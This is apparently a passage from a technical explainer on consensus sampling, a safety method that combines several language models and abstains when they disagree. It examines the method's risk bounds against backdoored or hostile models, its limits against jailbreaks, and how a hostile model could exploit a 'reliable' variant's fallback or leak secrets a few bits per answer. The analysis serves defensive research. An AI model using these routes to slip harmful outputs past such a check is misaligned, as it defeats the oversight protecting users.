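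Cutting unlikely tokens from a model's distribution makes the problem worse. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) applies the minimum to two real models token by token and abstains when they have no possible next token in common. With K2.6, one of the models it tested, this happened inside or just after the name of an animal. The company providing the model had already removed unlikely tokens, which in effect turned each model's soft veto into a hard one and reduced the overlap to exactly zero.

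Abstaining on disagreement is easier when the system only has to compare final answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) asked four models from different families the same questions and counted an answer only if all four agreed.

| Test | Correct when always answering | Correct when unanimous | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 97.3% | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 95.6% | 99.5% | 85.0% |
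| Olympiad problems (OlympiadBench) | 73.4% | 92.5% | 53.4% |

On two tests of broader knowledge, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, unanimous answers were right only 77% and 70% of the time, because the models often made the same error.

#### Enough safe models

The limit on risk compares the system with the safest $s$ models, so its usefulness depends on the developer's choice of $s$. Suppose $s$ is 2 but two of the three models always return the same harmful output. The two smallest probabilities for that output are then $10^{-6}$ and 1, which average one half. The algorithm accepts it three times out of four, and each round has a 50% chance of returning it. The theorem still holds, but the limit is above 50% because the safest two models include one that always returns the harmful output.

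A smaller $s$ is safer but makes abstention more likely. With $s=1$, the system limits the risk if at least one model is safe, but a single hostile model can make it abstain every time.

Kalai and colleagues expect consensus sampling to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted in a model, and an attacker would have to plant the same one in several models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around safety training, and the same prompt often works on many models. Errors that the models share limit consensus sampling as much as they limit any other veto.

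#### Few enough answers

The guarantee covers one answer at a time, as near access-freeness does. Kalai and colleagues show that the hostile models' influence on each answer is equivalent to choosing one of $R$ drafts written by the safe models, or abstaining. That choice has $R+1$ options, so it can carry at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits.

With four rounds this comes to about 2.3 bits. The credit card numbers in the image test took up 67 bits, so one answer could not reveal a full card number, but 29 answers could in principle. Other risks also add up with repeated use, and Kalai and colleagues leave repeated interactions for future work.

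The theorem also counts every abstention as safe. This is reasonable if the alternative is code that might contain a planted vulnerability, but less so if someone urgently needs medical advice.

### Removing abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often to be practical, and that hostile models can make it abstain even more. It proposes a variant called Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an answer. The first $R$ rounds are the same, except that the algorithm keeps a record of every rejected output. If it has rejected them all, it proceeds as follows:

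1. It makes a shortlist of the $s$ rejected outputs that had the highest chance of acceptance, or all of them if there were fewer than $s$.
2. For each output on the shortlist, it adds up the $n-s$ largest probabilities that any models gave it.
3. It returns the output with the highest total.

The paper's limit on risk has two terms:

$$P(U)\;\le\;R\,\mu(U)+(1-Z)^R\rho(U).$$

Here $\mu(U)$ is the average risk of the safe models, and $\rho(U)$ is the chance that the fallback returns something harmful. The first term is the limit for ordinary consensus sampling. The second is the chance of needing the fallback multiplied by $\rho(U)$.

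The paper treats the second term as negligible because $Z$ is above zero, so $(1-Z)^R$ shrinks towards zero as $R$ grows. But how quickly it shrinks depends on $Z$. If $Z$ is one in 50,000, $(1-Z)^R$ is still 0.998 after 100 rounds. The variant has replaced abstention with an assumption that the models overlap enough to make abstention rare anyway.

The paper's experiments do not satisfy that assumption. The term $(1-Z)^R$ is the rate at which ordinary consensus sampling abstains, which averaged 72% in the main setting. The table shows where the final answers came from. The paper reports the shares for safe models and abstention, and the shares for unsafe models are the remainder.

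| Setting | Method | Safe models | Unsafe models | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| | Reliable variant | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Half unsafe | Consensus sampling | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% |
| | Reliable variant | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| | Reliable variant | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

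The fallback chooses better than chance. In the main setting, 83% of the variant's answers came from safe models, compared with 72% of consensus sampling's answers, not counting abstentions. But the variant was also more than twice as likely to give a user an answer from an unsafe model. Whether the variant is an improvement depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than no answer.

These figures show which model wrote each answer, not whether the answer was harmful. The researchers also simulated the unsafe models by altering the safe models' distributions. The experiments therefore don't measure the risk that either theorem limits.

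In the earlier example with three models, consensus sampling returns the harmful output with a probability of at most four in a million after four rounds, and it abstains 13% of the time. The reliable variant would use its fallback in those cases. Its shortlist has two places, so if at least three of the four draws were the harmful output, that output is on the shortlist. The fallback then returns it, because its largest probability is 1 and a safe answer's is 0.6. This happens about 5% of the time, which is more than 10,000 times the limit for consensus sampling. The second step of the fallback favours outputs with a very high probability under a few models, and a hostile model can assign such a probability to a harmful output.

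The paper also proposes a feedback step that stops using a model for similar tasks if it strongly favoured an answer that later turned out to be unsafe. This step identified unsafe models with about 90% accuracy in the simulations. It requires someone to recognise the unsafe answer first, but Kalai and colleagues designed consensus sampling for harms that nobody can recognise.

Kalai and colleagues also show that any rule that always answers has a worst-case risk of at least $1/Z$ times the average risk of the safe models. When the overlap is large, this factor is small, but abstention is also rare and a few more rounds would nearly eliminate it. In the three-model example, going from four rounds to ten lowers abstention from 13% to 0.6%, and the risk stays below ten in a million. When the overlap is tiny, $1/Z$ is very large, and no rule that always answers can guarantee a low risk.
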